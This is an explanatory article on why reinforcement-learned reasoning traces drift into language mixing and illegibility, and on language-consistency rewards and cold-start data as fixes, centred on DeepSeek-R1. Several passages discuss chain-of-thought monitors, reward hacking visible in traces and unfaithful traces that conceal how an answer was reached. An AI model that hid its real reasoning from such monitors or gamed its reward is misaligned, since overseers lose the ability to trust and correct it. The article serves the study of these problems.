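# Language-consistency rewards and cold-start data as fixes for unreadable reasoning traces

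## What goes wrong with reasoning traces, and what are the two fixes?

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a large language model writes to work through a problem before giving its final answer. On a hard mathematics question, the trace can contain thousands of words of attempts, checks and corrections, even when the answer is a single number. Developers train models to write traces because doing so makes the models more accurate on mathematics, programming and science problems.

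Much of this training rewards the model for a correct answer and ignores how the trace reads. As a result, the traces can move away from ordinary readable language, a problem called trace drift. It became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model whose traces mixed languages and were hard to read. DeepSeek-AI's paper describing the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also presented two fixes. A language-consistency reward is an extra reward for keeping the trace in the target language, usually the language of the question. Cold-start data is a set of readable example traces that the model learns to imitate before the reward-based training begins.

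### Training on the answer alone

A language model first learns to predict text from web pages and books, and the result is called a base model. Developers can then apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example texts. At both stages the model learns the wording itself, and any departure from the examples counts as an error.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends on the final answer, not the reasoning steps in the trace. For a mathematics question, DeepSeek's program compares the model's answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming question, it runs the code against test cases.

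*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning trace to a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers inside it, because when training rewards only the final answer, it shapes both only through what they contribute to that answer. Two traces that reach the right answer earn the same reward, even if one is a clear English derivation and the other a private shorthand. The wording does not become random, because training starts from a base model that strongly tends to write natural language, but the reward does nothing to preserve that tendency.

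The usual training procedure does limit changes in wording to some extent, because it penalizes the model for moving too far from a fixed earlier copy of itself, called the reference model. DeepSeek expected thousands of training steps to change the model a lot, so it periodically replaced the reference with the latest version. After each replacement, the penalty no longer held the model close to its original starting point.

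### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1-Zero to find out how far reinforcement learning could go without supervised fine-tuning. It trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with one reward for accuracy and another for format, which required only that the model put its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. In the prompt, DeepSeek asked the model only to reason first and then answer. It deliberately didn't ask for reflection or a particular problem-solving strategy, so that it could see what the training produced on its own.

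The model's average score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 77.9% at the end, according to the current version of the paper. The January 2025 version gave a final score of 71.0%. The traces also grew longer, and the model began to go back over its earlier steps and try other approaches.

The same paper lists "poor readability, and language mixing" as the model's drawbacks. Language mixing means using more than one human language in a trace, or a language other than the question's. "Poor readability" is vaguer, and DeepSeek's details concern layout as much as reasoning. Responses lacked formatting to highlight the answer for the user, and the summary after the trace contained only the final result. Elsewhere the paper calls the output of a later training stage "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" and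 mentions long paragraphs and blocks of code. These descriptions don't establish that a patient bilingual reader would have been unable to follow R1-Zero's mathematics.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek-AI notes that the base model's training data are mostly Chinese and English and that this "might be the cause" of the language mixing. This accounts well for which two languages appear, but it doesn't explain why reinforcement learning would favour switching between them. Explaining that requires looking at how the algorithm assigns credit.

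### How a habit gets reinforced

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of G responses, and each response i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes the response's advantage, which is the distance of its reward above or below the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

`A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)`

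Training makes a response with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can go. If the responses in a group are all wrong or all right, none scores above the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to one question. Four mix Chinese and English, and three of those are correct. The other four are entirely in English, and one of those is correct. If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. The average advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5 for the mixed responses and (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5 for the English ones. The update therefore makes mixing more likely, even though the reward doesn't depend on language.

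This happens because the advantage applies to the whole response. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, points out that every token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to a correct answer gets rewarded, including those in tangents and dead ends. A switch into Chinese halfway through a correct solution gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

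In a single group, the association between mixing and correctness may be luck, which largely averages out over thousands of groups. If the association persists, switching languages may really help the model, or something else may link mixing to correctness. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured such an association in a small model trained with GRPO, whose mixed responses scored above their group's mean through the early part of training.

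*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can favor a reasoning language that doesn't help the model solve problems. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to give a small model two habits. In one, it reasoned in English, answered correctly when the question was labeled "Distribution: A", and refused to answer when the label was "Distribution: B". In the other, it reasoned in Chinese and did the reverse. Refusals came with the same kind of reasoning as correct answers, so neither language was better for solving the problems. The researchers then ran GRPO on the B questions alone, rewarding correct answers but not language, and the training favored Chinese reasoning. Because they had built in the link between language and correctness, the result shows that the mechanism exists,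 but not how often such links arise in ordinary training.

The same paper contains a simple, idealised mathematical model in which training adjusts the weights of a fixed set of habits. Habits that earn less than the best available reward fade towards zero. Among habits that tie for the best reward, the one most common in the base model keeps growing relative to the others, merely because it started out more common.

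### Mixing, illegibility and unfaithfulness

People who call reasoning traces unreadable may mean any of three problems, and a trace can have one without the others. The examples that follow are invented and use the question of what a shirt cost originally if it costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount.

A trace that mixes languages might read: "80 dollars is what remains after the discount, 也就是原价的80%, so the original price is 80 / 0.8 = 100." A reader who knows only English would miss the step in Chinese, which means "that is, 80% of the original price".

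Legibility is how well a human or another model can follow a reasoning trace. A trace can be illegible even when it stays in one language. For example, it might read, "Eighty under shirt, lift the twenty marinade, overturn point eight, hundred stands." Every word is English and the answer is right, but no one could reconstruct the argument. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 cohort of the research programme SPAR, found real cases in small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 and trained on mathematics. Several set-ups, especially those that sampled words more randomly, combined high accuracy with nonsensical tokens in the traces.

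Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Unfaithfulness is harder to see than unreadability. Suppose the prompt accidentally includes an answer key and the model copies 100 from it, but the trace reads, "The sale price is 80% of the original, so the original is 80 / 0.8 = 100." The trace is clear and in one language, but it doesn't show that the model copied the answer.

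Surface fluency can hide both of the latter problems. It means that the text is well formed and in one language, whether or not anyone can follow the reasoning. A grammatical English paragraph whose steps don't connect is fluent but illegible, and the answer-key trace is fluent and legible but unfaithful.

Measurements do not always distinguish these problems. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade the legibility of traces from 0 to 4. Gibberish and clear traces in a language other than the prompt's both score 0, while traces that mix languages and traces in which some parts make no sense both score 2. A low score alone therefore does not show which problem a trace has. They separately grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer, and a trace in a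 foreign language can get full marks for it. They do not measure faithfulness because, they argue, no one can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the trace.

### Who wants readable traces

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive for the cold-start data as primarily "product-driven". Users read the trace, and a response that changes language partway through is harder to understand and less satisfying. DeepSeek also wanted traces that sound like a person thinking. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while the finished R1 more often writes "I", which users find more engaging. DeepSeek acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

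Readable traces also matter to people who oversee AI systems. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's traces and flags signs of misbehaviour so that a developer can block or review the response. Korbak and colleagues report that when models exploit a flaw in their reward, their traces often show it in phrases such as "Let's hack". They argue that on difficult tasks some of the reasoning must appear in the trace, because in the standard architecture a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists such monitoring as one of the company's layers of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review.

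Users and overseers need different things from a trace. A user who reads only English can't follow a paragraph that switches to Chinese, but a monitor that handles both languages may be able to. For an overseer, the greater risks are a trace that no one can decode and a clear one that omits the real reason for an action. A satisfied user may never notice that omission. Korbak and colleagues name further growth in outcome-based training as one way traces could become unreadable. They also stress that even today's traces are incomplete records of the reasoning behind an answer.

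### The fixes in the R1 pipeline

DeepSeek-R1, the model that the company released for general use, starts from the same base model as R1-Zero and goes through four stages:

1. Cold start. DeepSeek fine-tunes the base model on thousands of long, readable traces, most of them reworked from R1-Zero's own output.
2. First reinforcement learning stage. The model trains on mathematics, code, science and logic problems, as R1-Zero did, but the language-consistency reward, based on the share of the trace's words that are in the target language, now adds to the reward for accuracy.
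3. Second supervised stage. DeepSeek has the model from stage 2 write many solutions and keeps only correct ones, discarding traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. It combines about 600,000 of these samples with about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tunes the base model afresh on the whole set.
4. Second reinforcement learning stage. Training covers general requests as well as reasoning problems, with added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

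In the paper, Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are the intermediate models produced by stages 1, 2 and 3. Selection for readability happens twice, first in the cold-start data and again in the much larger stage 3 dataset.

The language-consistency reward directly targets only language mixing. It measures the share of words in the target language, so the "marinade" trace above would receive the full reward. Cold-start data reduces mixing and also improves legibility, because the examples show the model what an orderly solution looks like. Neither fix addresses unfaithfulness, because neither compares the trace with the computation behind the answer. Both might even make it worse, since Korbak and colleagues warn that training that directly shapes the trace, for instance towards a certain style, could make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

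The fixes also differ in when they act. Cold-start data shapes the model's habits before reinforcement learning begins, and later training can erode them. DeepSeek saw this in the first reinforcement learning stage, where traces often mixed languages despite the cold start, particularly when the training questions came in several languages. In response, DeepSeek added the language-consistency reward to reinforcement learning.

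## How does rewarding the target language work?

*DeepSeek-R1* defines the language-consistency reward with a simple formula:

`R_language = (target-language words in the trace) / (all words in the trace)`

The reward is the fraction of words in the trace that are in the target language, so a trace with 60 target-language words in every 100 earns 0.6. DeepSeek adds this number directly to the rest of the reward, both on reasoning problems and on general requests such as writing tasks, where another model scores the response. Both reinforcement learning stages of the R1 pipeline use the language reward.

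DeepSeek's formula applies no multiplier to the language-consistency reward, so on a mathematics problem a fully consistent trace earns 1 point, the same as a correct answer. The definition doesn't specify what counts as a word, how to identify each word's language, or whether to include formulas and code. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) warns that a language-consistency reward needs careful design and that the unit of scoring may matter a great deal. It describes DeepSeek's reward as a share of tokens, although DeepSeek's formula refers to words.

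### From reward to advantage

What a trace's reward does in training depends on the other responses in its group, because GRPO converts rewards into advantages. Suppose a model answers an English question four times, and some of its traces contain Chinese. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the language share, multiplied by a weight, comes on top. (The reward for correct formatting is the same for all four, so it cancels out.) The advantages are then:

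| Response | Accuracy alone | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 60% English | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Correct, 100% English | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Wrong, 100% English | −1.00 | −0.99 | −0.93 | −0.83 |
| Wrong, 90% English | −1.00 | −1.01 | −1.04 | −1.06 |

At DeepSeek's weight of 1, the four rewards are 1.6, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, with a mean of 1.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Training still reinforces the correct mixed trace, but half as strongly as before, and it reinforces the correct English trace almost three times as strongly as the mixed one. Training would discourage the correct mixed trace only if the weight exceeded about 1.8, which would put that trace's reward below the group mean.

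The advantage applies to the whole response, so when the mixed trace gets a lower one, its sound English steps are also reinforced less. It takes many groups, in which similar steps also appear in purely English traces, for training to discourage the language switching specifically.

The reward has a very different effect when all the answers are equally good or bad. If four wrong answers have traces that are 90%, 95%, 100% and 100% English, accuracy alone gives each an advantage of zero. Adding the language share makes the rewards 0.90, 0.95, 1 and 1. Their standard deviation is only about 0.04, and dividing by it produces advantages of about −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90. A gap of ten percentage points in language therefore moves the model as strongly as the difference between right and wrong did in the first group, and the two wrong answers with fully English traces are strongly reinforced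 just for their language.

Lowering the weight doesn't help here. If the language share counts for a tenth as much, the differences between the rewards shrink tenfold, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. They are also the same when all four answers are correct, so training then discourages a correct solution because a tenth of its words are Chinese. The effective strength of the reward therefore depends on question difficulty as well as on the weight, because the model can learn only from the language reward on questions it always solves or always fails.

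At a weight of 1, the reward also produces ties. A correct trace wholly in another language earns 1 + 0, and a wrong trace wholly in the target language earns 0 + 1. GRPO uses only the total, so it gives both the same advantage. Ties are likely when a model reasons better in another language than in the language of the question. Suppose the question is in Ukrainian, and the model writes two correct traces that are almost entirely English, with Ukrainian shares of 2% and 4%, and two wrong traces with shares of 98% and 100%. The rewards are 1.02, 1.04, 0.98 and 1.00, and the advantages are about 0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and −0.45, so a few stray words determine how strongly training favours or discourages each trace. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of adding rewards before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When one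 reward falls as another rises, their sum hardly varies, and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns noise into large advantages.

### Changing the normalization

One remedy is to divide by the standard deviation of a larger set of responses. Mistral does this in *Magistral* (2025), the paper on its first reasoning model. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward, as GRPO does, but then divides by the standard deviation across a minibatch, which can include responses to many questions. If the first group of four and the all-wrong group made up one minibatch, the all-wrong group's advantages would shrink from −1.51, −0.30, 0.90 and 0.90 to about −0.20, −0.04, 0.12 and 0.12. Small differences in language then produce only small advantages, and lowering the weight of the language reward does weaken its effect.

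*GDPO* (2026) instead normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results, and rescales the sum across the batch. This preserves distinctions that GRPO loses when different combinations of rewards have the same total, but it can also strengthen the language reward. In the first group, the accuracy rewards become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the language shares become about −1.68, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.15. The correct mixed trace gets a sum of −0.68, so training would discourage it, whereas GRPO at a weight of 1 still reinforced it. Giving the normalized language reward a weight below about 0.6 would prevent this. The all-wrong group would still produce a strong language signal, because GDPO divides the language shares by their own small standard deviation.

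### Proportions, bonuses and strict conditions

DeepSeek's reward is a proportion, so it gives partial credit. A trace that is 10% in the target language scores slightly higher than one that is 5%, so the reward can guide even a model that starts far from the goal. Every foreign word lowers the reward, but only very slightly in a long trace. Li and colleagues tested the finished R1 on Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems. The trace changed language at least once on 27.1% of the problems, yet only 0.38% of all tokens were in a language other than the question's. If the reward simply counted tokens, the average response would lose about 0.004 of a point. A proportion reward therefore barely discourages brief switches when accuracy varies within the group, but strongly discourages them when it doesn't.

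The share of words in the target language also depends on the trace's length. A trace with 40 foreign words out of 100 scores 0.6. If the model adds another 100 words in the target language, the score rises to 0.8, even though all 40 foreign words remain.

Mistral uses a fixed bonus instead of a sliding scale. A response gets 0.1 for correct formatting, another 0.9 for a correct answer, and another 0.1 if the language classifier fastText finds that the question, trace and final answer are all in the same language. The classifier assigns one language to each part as a whole, so a trace with a few foreign terms can pass. The bonus is too small to outweigh accuracy, since a correct response that fails the language check gets 1.0 and a wrong one that passes gets 0.2. Mistral also subtracts up to 0.1 from responses that run close to or past the length limit, so excessive length can lower the reward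 as much as failing the language check.

A pass mark gives no reward for improvements that don't cross it. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tests a bonus of 0.5 for traces that have at least half their words in the target language and more than ten words in total. The minimum length stops the model from getting the bonus with a very short response. All four traces in the first example would pass this test, so the advantages would be the same as with accuracy alone. A model that never reaches the mark never gets the bonus, so it can't learn from it.

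The same study compares this bonus with a proportion reward, also at a weight of 0.5, in a small Llama model that the researchers trained on arithmetic problems in Ukrainian. Without a language reward, only 0.3% of the words in the trained model's output were Ukrainian. The proportion reward raised the share to 81.6% and the bonus raised it to 85.0%, with nearly identical accuracy. The bonus's low pass mark of 50% may have been enough because this model drifted into writing whole traces in English rather than inserting single English words. If a model wrote mostly in the target language and switched for a phrase at a time, that pass mark would not discourage the switching. The researchers also tried leaving the reward unchanged and replacing any response that was at least half English with a new sample, which produced a share of 88.0%.

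Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, avoid an unreachable pass mark by starting low and raising it during training. They divide the trace into lines and calculate the share written in the target language, leaving out lines that contain only mathematics. The mark starts at 10%. Every 40 training steps, they check the correct, well-formatted responses, and if at least 90% of them meet the mark, they raise it by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%. Their test of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, shows why the mark needs to rise gradually. On one benchmark with questions in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, the model wrote only about 6% to 10% of its reasoning steps in the question's language, and essentially none of its responses were both correct and at least 90% consistent.

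They considered rewarding the share directly, as DeepSeek does, but rejected it because models adapt slowly to reasoning in another language. They argue that constant pressure for a higher share could make a model sacrifice reasoning for consistency. Their bonus also applies only to correct answers. A correct response earns 1.1 if it meets the language threshold and 1 if it doesn't, while a wrong one earns 0.1 in any language. Badly formatted or repetitive responses earn 0. A correct trace in the wrong language therefore no longer earns the same reward as a wrong trace in the right language. A group of well-formed wrong answers gives no language signal, but a group of correct answers still gives one at full strength.

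A reward can require the target language instead of adding a bonus for it. *LANG* (2026) gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer is correct, its format is valid, and both its trace and its answer are in the language of the question. Any other response earns 0, including a correct solution in the wrong language.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Natively*, go further with a model called M-Thinker. They run the language-detection library langdetect on the trace and the final answer. If it detects any language other than the question's in either, the response earns −1, even if the answer is correct. Otherwise, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 1, plus up to 1 more depending on how closely the intermediate results match those in the model's own English solution.

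This penalty ranks a wrong answer in the right language above a correct answer in the wrong one, reversing the usual priority. In the first example, if the detector catches both mixed traces and we leave out the extra credit for matching the English solution, the correct mixed trace gets an advantage of about −0.90 and the wrong English trace gets about +0.30. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty because they consider small bonuses too weak a constraint.

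A strict condition gives no credit to a nearly consistent response. If every response in a group fails the check, they all earn −1, so their advantages are zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by first using supervised fine-tuning so that the model can produce valid responses. Before each round of reinforcement learning, they also sample eight responses to each question and keep the question only if some, but not all, are correct and consistent.

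The designs differ most clearly in how they rank four simple cases. The table gives the total reward for a well-formatted response of acceptable length, excluding DeepSeek's format reward.

| Design | Correct, target language | Correct, other language | Wrong, target language | Wrong, other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion, weight 1 (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Proportion, weight 0.5 (*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
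| Fixed bonus (*Magistral*) | 1.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bonus for correct answers only (Wang and colleagues) | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| All conditions required (*LANG*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for inconsistency (Zhang and colleagues) | 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The training objective's penalty for moving away from the reference model can work against all of these rewards. It discourages the model from switching languages, because a trace in a new language is very unlike what the reference model would write. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the switch, so they replace the reference with the current model whenever the measured distance between the two passes a threshold. Mistral removes the penalty, mainly to save computation.

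### Counting words by language

All of these designs need a program to identify a text's language, which is difficult for mathematical reasoning because formulas and code use Latin letters in almost every language. If a program counted the letters in "x + y = 5" as English words, a Chinese trace with 60 Chinese words and 40 symbols would score 0.6, the same as the mixed trace in the first example, although a Chinese reader would not call it mixed. Such a reward would encourage the model to write fewer formulas.

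Researchers therefore remove this material before counting. Mistral removes code blocks and mathematics written in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for formulas. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* also removes symbols and typesetting commands, then sorts the remaining words by script, such as Korean, Cyrillic or Latin. It puts words that mix English letters with another script in a separate category.

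The measured share of the target language also depends on the unit counted. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so a program has to determine where each word ends. Li and colleagues give the example "我记得有 polynomial long division 这种方法", which means "I remember there's a method called polynomial long division". Splitting it at spaces gives two Chinese pieces and three English words, so the sentence would be 40% Chinese. Dividing the Chinese into ordinary words gives five, for a share of 63%. Counting each Chinese character as a word gives 73%, and counting every character and letter gives 27%. Counting by lines, as Wang and colleagues do, would probably classify the whole sentence as Chinese. It would also give a two-word line the same weight as a long paragraph.

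Names and technical terms raise a different problem, because they may belong in the text. A Chinese speaker may write "Cauchy" or "Dijkstra" in Latin letters, and points in a geometry problem are usually A, B and C. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* found such terms in traces that were otherwise in the target language, along with English headings such as "Initial Investment" above steps written in Korean. Even in some models that kept mostly to the target language, about 15% to 20% of the words were English. The headings are clearly language mixing, but the names and labels often aren't. A proportion reward treats both alike, so a model may have to avoid terms that a native speaker would use to get the maximum reward of 1. A pass mark slightly below 100% allows such terms, which is why Wang and colleagues count a response as consistent in their evaluation if at least 90% of its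 steps are in the target language.

Sorting text by script can separate English from Korean, but not languages that share a script, such as English and French or Russian and Ukrainian. Chinese characters are also ambiguous because Japanese uses them. Mistral's training questions included French, Spanish, Italian and German, which all use the Latin alphabet. To distinguish such languages, a developer has to use a classifier that recognises their words and typical letter sequences. Classifiers are more reliable on long passages than on single words, since words like "table" and "solution" are both English and French. This favours judging a whole trace at once, but doing so can miss a short switch to another language.

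Mixing is also harder to detect in Chinese traces than in English ones. In an English trace, a Chinese character is almost always a sign of mixing, because formulas, code and units rarely contain one. In a Chinese trace, a Latin letter may belong to an English word, a variable, a function, a unit or a name, and the program has to tell them apart. Li and colleagues filter out formulas and then separate the two languages using ASCII, a basic character set that includes unaccented Latin letters but no Chinese characters. Any "sin" or "mod" that the filter missed would count as English. By this method, R1 switched language on 27.1% of the Chinese problems and none of the English ones. Such errors can only raise the Chinese figure, though many of the switches Li and colleagues show from another model's traces are unmistakable, including whole sentences in English. A reward built on the same method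 would sometimes penalize a Chinese trace for ordinary mathematics, but would hardly ever make that mistake with an English one.

### Word order, logic and meaning

English nonsense such as the "marinade" trace would score 100% even with a perfect word counter. So would a clear solution with its words shuffled, a statement that the original price was 80% of the sale price, or the word "price" repeated a thousand times. Language classifiers have a similar limitation because they rely mainly on which words and short letter sequences occur in a text.

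Some developers add separate rules, such as the minimum length in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* and the repetition check used by Wang and colleagues, to catch the crudest failures. Neither these rules nor the accuracy reward tests whether one step follows from another. M-Thinker's comparison with an English solution comes closest to judging the content of the trace, but it checks for matching intermediate results, not whether a reader could follow the argument between them.

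## How does training on readable traces first shape later reasoning?

Cold-start data gives a model examples of orderly reasoning to imitate. Each example is a complete trace, written in one language, that works out what the question asks, goes through the problem step by step and checks the result. Supervised fine-tuning on these traces makes the model more likely to write similar ones, and reinforcement learning then starts from the fine-tuned model. The model can learn order from these examples even though a program that counts words can't detect it.

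### Moving the starting point

Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Curriculum*, write the training objective of a cold start as

`J(θ) = E[log π_θ(y, z | x)]`

Here x is a question, z an example trace and y its answer. π_θ(y, z | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to that exact trace and answer, and E is the average over all the examples. The logarithm is a sum with one term per token, so every word of the trace contributes to it.

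Reinforcement learning can only work on responses that the model writes itself, so its effect depends on how the model writes when training begins. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model writes 16 responses to each question. Suppose that half of a model's traces mix languages before the cold start and 2% do afterwards. Before the cold start, nearly every group of 16 contains both mixed and single-language traces, so training can favour mixing whenever the mixed traces are correct more often. After it, about 72% of the groups (0.98 to the power of 16) contain no mixed traces. In those groups, training reinforces some single-language responses and discourages others. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the model's tendency to write in that language stays roughly the same.

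A simple model separates what the cold start changes from what it leaves alone. Let p be the share of traces that mix languages, and suppose that one adjustable number controls p through a logistic curve. If mixed traces earn an average reward of r_mixed and the others earn r_single, then training pushes that number up or down in proportion to

`p × (1 − p) × (r_mixed − r_single)`

This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When p is 0.5, the first two factors multiply to 0.25. When p is 0.02, they multiply to about 0.02, so the push is roughly 13 times weaker. The cold start lowers p but doesn't change the difference in rewards. If mixed traces still get higher rewards, the push still favours mixing, and it strengthens as mixing becomes more common. When mixing starts at 2% in this model, reaching 10% takes about three-quarters of the time needed to reach 50%. A short training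 run could therefore look stable when a longer one would not. A language-consistency reward changes the difference in rewards, and can reverse the push if it is large enough. A real network has no single parameter that controls mixing, so the numbers are only illustrative.

In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, the penalty for moving away from the reference model does little to keep the model close to its cold-start version. The penalty's coefficient is only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaces the reference model every 400 steps, so the cold-start model can be the reference for the first 400 steps at most.

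### How DeepSeek made its cold-start data

The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* covers the cold start in a sentence, which mentions thousands of examples with a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process". DeepSeek gives the full procedure in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*:

1. DeepSeek collects thousands of varied reasoning questions.
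2. R1-Zero writes several traces for each question at a temperature of 1.0. At this setting the model picks each word with the probability it has assigned to it, so the attempts differ from one another.
3. Filters keep only traces with a correct final answer and a readable format. For mathematics, the algebra program SymPy compares the answer with the reference, so that two ways of writing the same expression can match. Other rules detect repetition and language mixing.
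4. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, rewrites the surviving traces and their summaries in a more human-friendly form. To remove language mixing, its instructions include "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question."
5. Because R1-Zero's summaries contained only the final answer, a separate prompt asks for a short, well-formatted solution based on the trace.
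6. Human annotators check the rewritten examples.

Human annotators also set the style at the start by rewriting some of R1-Zero's traces in a natural, conversational way. DeepSeek then prompts a language model with pairs of original and rewritten traces as examples, and the model rewrites further traces in the same style. A modest amount of human writing can thus set the tone of thousands of traces. People handle the data again in the final check.

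The language-mixing filter and the translation instruction seem to do the same job, and DeepSeek doesn't explain how they work together. Perhaps the filter discards badly mixed traces, while translation deals with small remnants of mixing and with traces written wholly in the wrong language.

Translating a trace is also riskier than translating ordinary text. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, points out that traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens and that developers rarely train or test translation systems on them. A small error can break the logic of everything that follows. Before translating its own English traces, the Cohere team removed any that switched languages or discussed translation, along with prompts whose requirements translation would break, such as an exact word count. DeepSeek relied on human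 annotators to catch translation errors but doesn't report how many traces they rejected.

DeepSeek's prompt for the short solution, the summary that users read after the trace, instructs the model to stay faithful to the trace and add no new reasoning steps. DeepSeek publishes no such instruction for rewriting the trace itself, so it is unclear whether a polished trace still reflects how R1-Zero got its answer.

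Programming problems and very easy questions needed extra preparation. DeepSeek collected 5,151 programming problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, both competition sites. The original test cases weren't public, so an older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new ones. DeepSeek discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, then selected tests that known wrong solutions failed. It also added very easy problems such as "1 + 1 = ?", and prompted DeepSeek-V3 with examples of two- or three-sentence traces so that the training data would also include reasoning that stops early.

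### The conversational style

DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that start by making sense of the problem and then reason in detail, with reflection and verification. One of its published training examples, for a competition mathematics problem, includes the line "Hmm, okay, let me break this down."

DeepSeek warns that R1's reasoning style may create unwarranted trust. It also cautions that the vivid patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. The hesitation and reconsideration in R1's traces partly reflect a style that annotators chose, but not entirely, because similar language appeared in R1-Zero, which was trained without the annotators' examples. Partway through its training, R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" before going back over an equation.

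Such phrases also don't reliably indicate better reasoning. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) trains models that work with images and text on either traces with "aha moment" patterns or traces picked at random from a larger model's output. The models trained on the random traces scored consistently higher.

DeepSeek also had reason to be wary of supervised training, because human-written solutions often omit the reflection and checking that help a model solve hard problems. A model that imitates them may explore less. DeepSeek also suggests that R1-Zero's raw traces may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors". The cold start is a compromise that takes its reasoning from R1-Zero and its style from people. If converting the raw traces into conversational prose removes a useful feature, the model can't learn that feature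 from the examples.

### The second, larger set of traces

After the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning samples, at least 60 times as many as in a cold-start set of a few thousand. Simple rules could not score the model's answers to some of the new questions, so DeepSeek-V3 judged those answers against a reference answer.

DeepSeek still had to filter these samples for readability, even though the model that wrote them had already gone through the cold start and training with the language-consistency reward. The finished set, including general tasks, has 804,745 samples averaging about 5,400 tokens. Mathematics (395,285 samples) and code (211,129) make up about three-quarters of the total.

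DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on this set. The first-stage model could therefore influence the final one only through the selected traces, and any habit from reinforcement learning that didn't appear in them was lost. The filter is cruder than the language-consistency reward, because a brief switch of language that barely lowers the reward can remove the whole trace if the filter detects it. A question also drops out of the set if the model can solve it only with traces that fail the filter.

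The filter removes traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, all of which a program can detect without following the argument. A trace in short English paragraphs would pass even if it skipped an essential step. The filter therefore removes language mixing directly, but improves legibility only as far as layout affects it.

For some of the general tasks in the set, DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write reasoning before the answer, in short, conversational paragraphs without technical formatting. Each trace had to begin with the user's situation, including any unstated needs. A greeting such as "hello" got no trace. Annotators checked the results, and DeepSeek reports that these "artificial reasoning traces" made the model better at interpreting requests, for instance by drawing attention to the requested format.

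Besides training on this much larger set of examples, DeepSeek kept the language-consistency reward for the second reinforcement learning stage, which ran for 1,700 steps. It also lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher temperatures at this stage produced incoherent text.

### How strongly examples set the language

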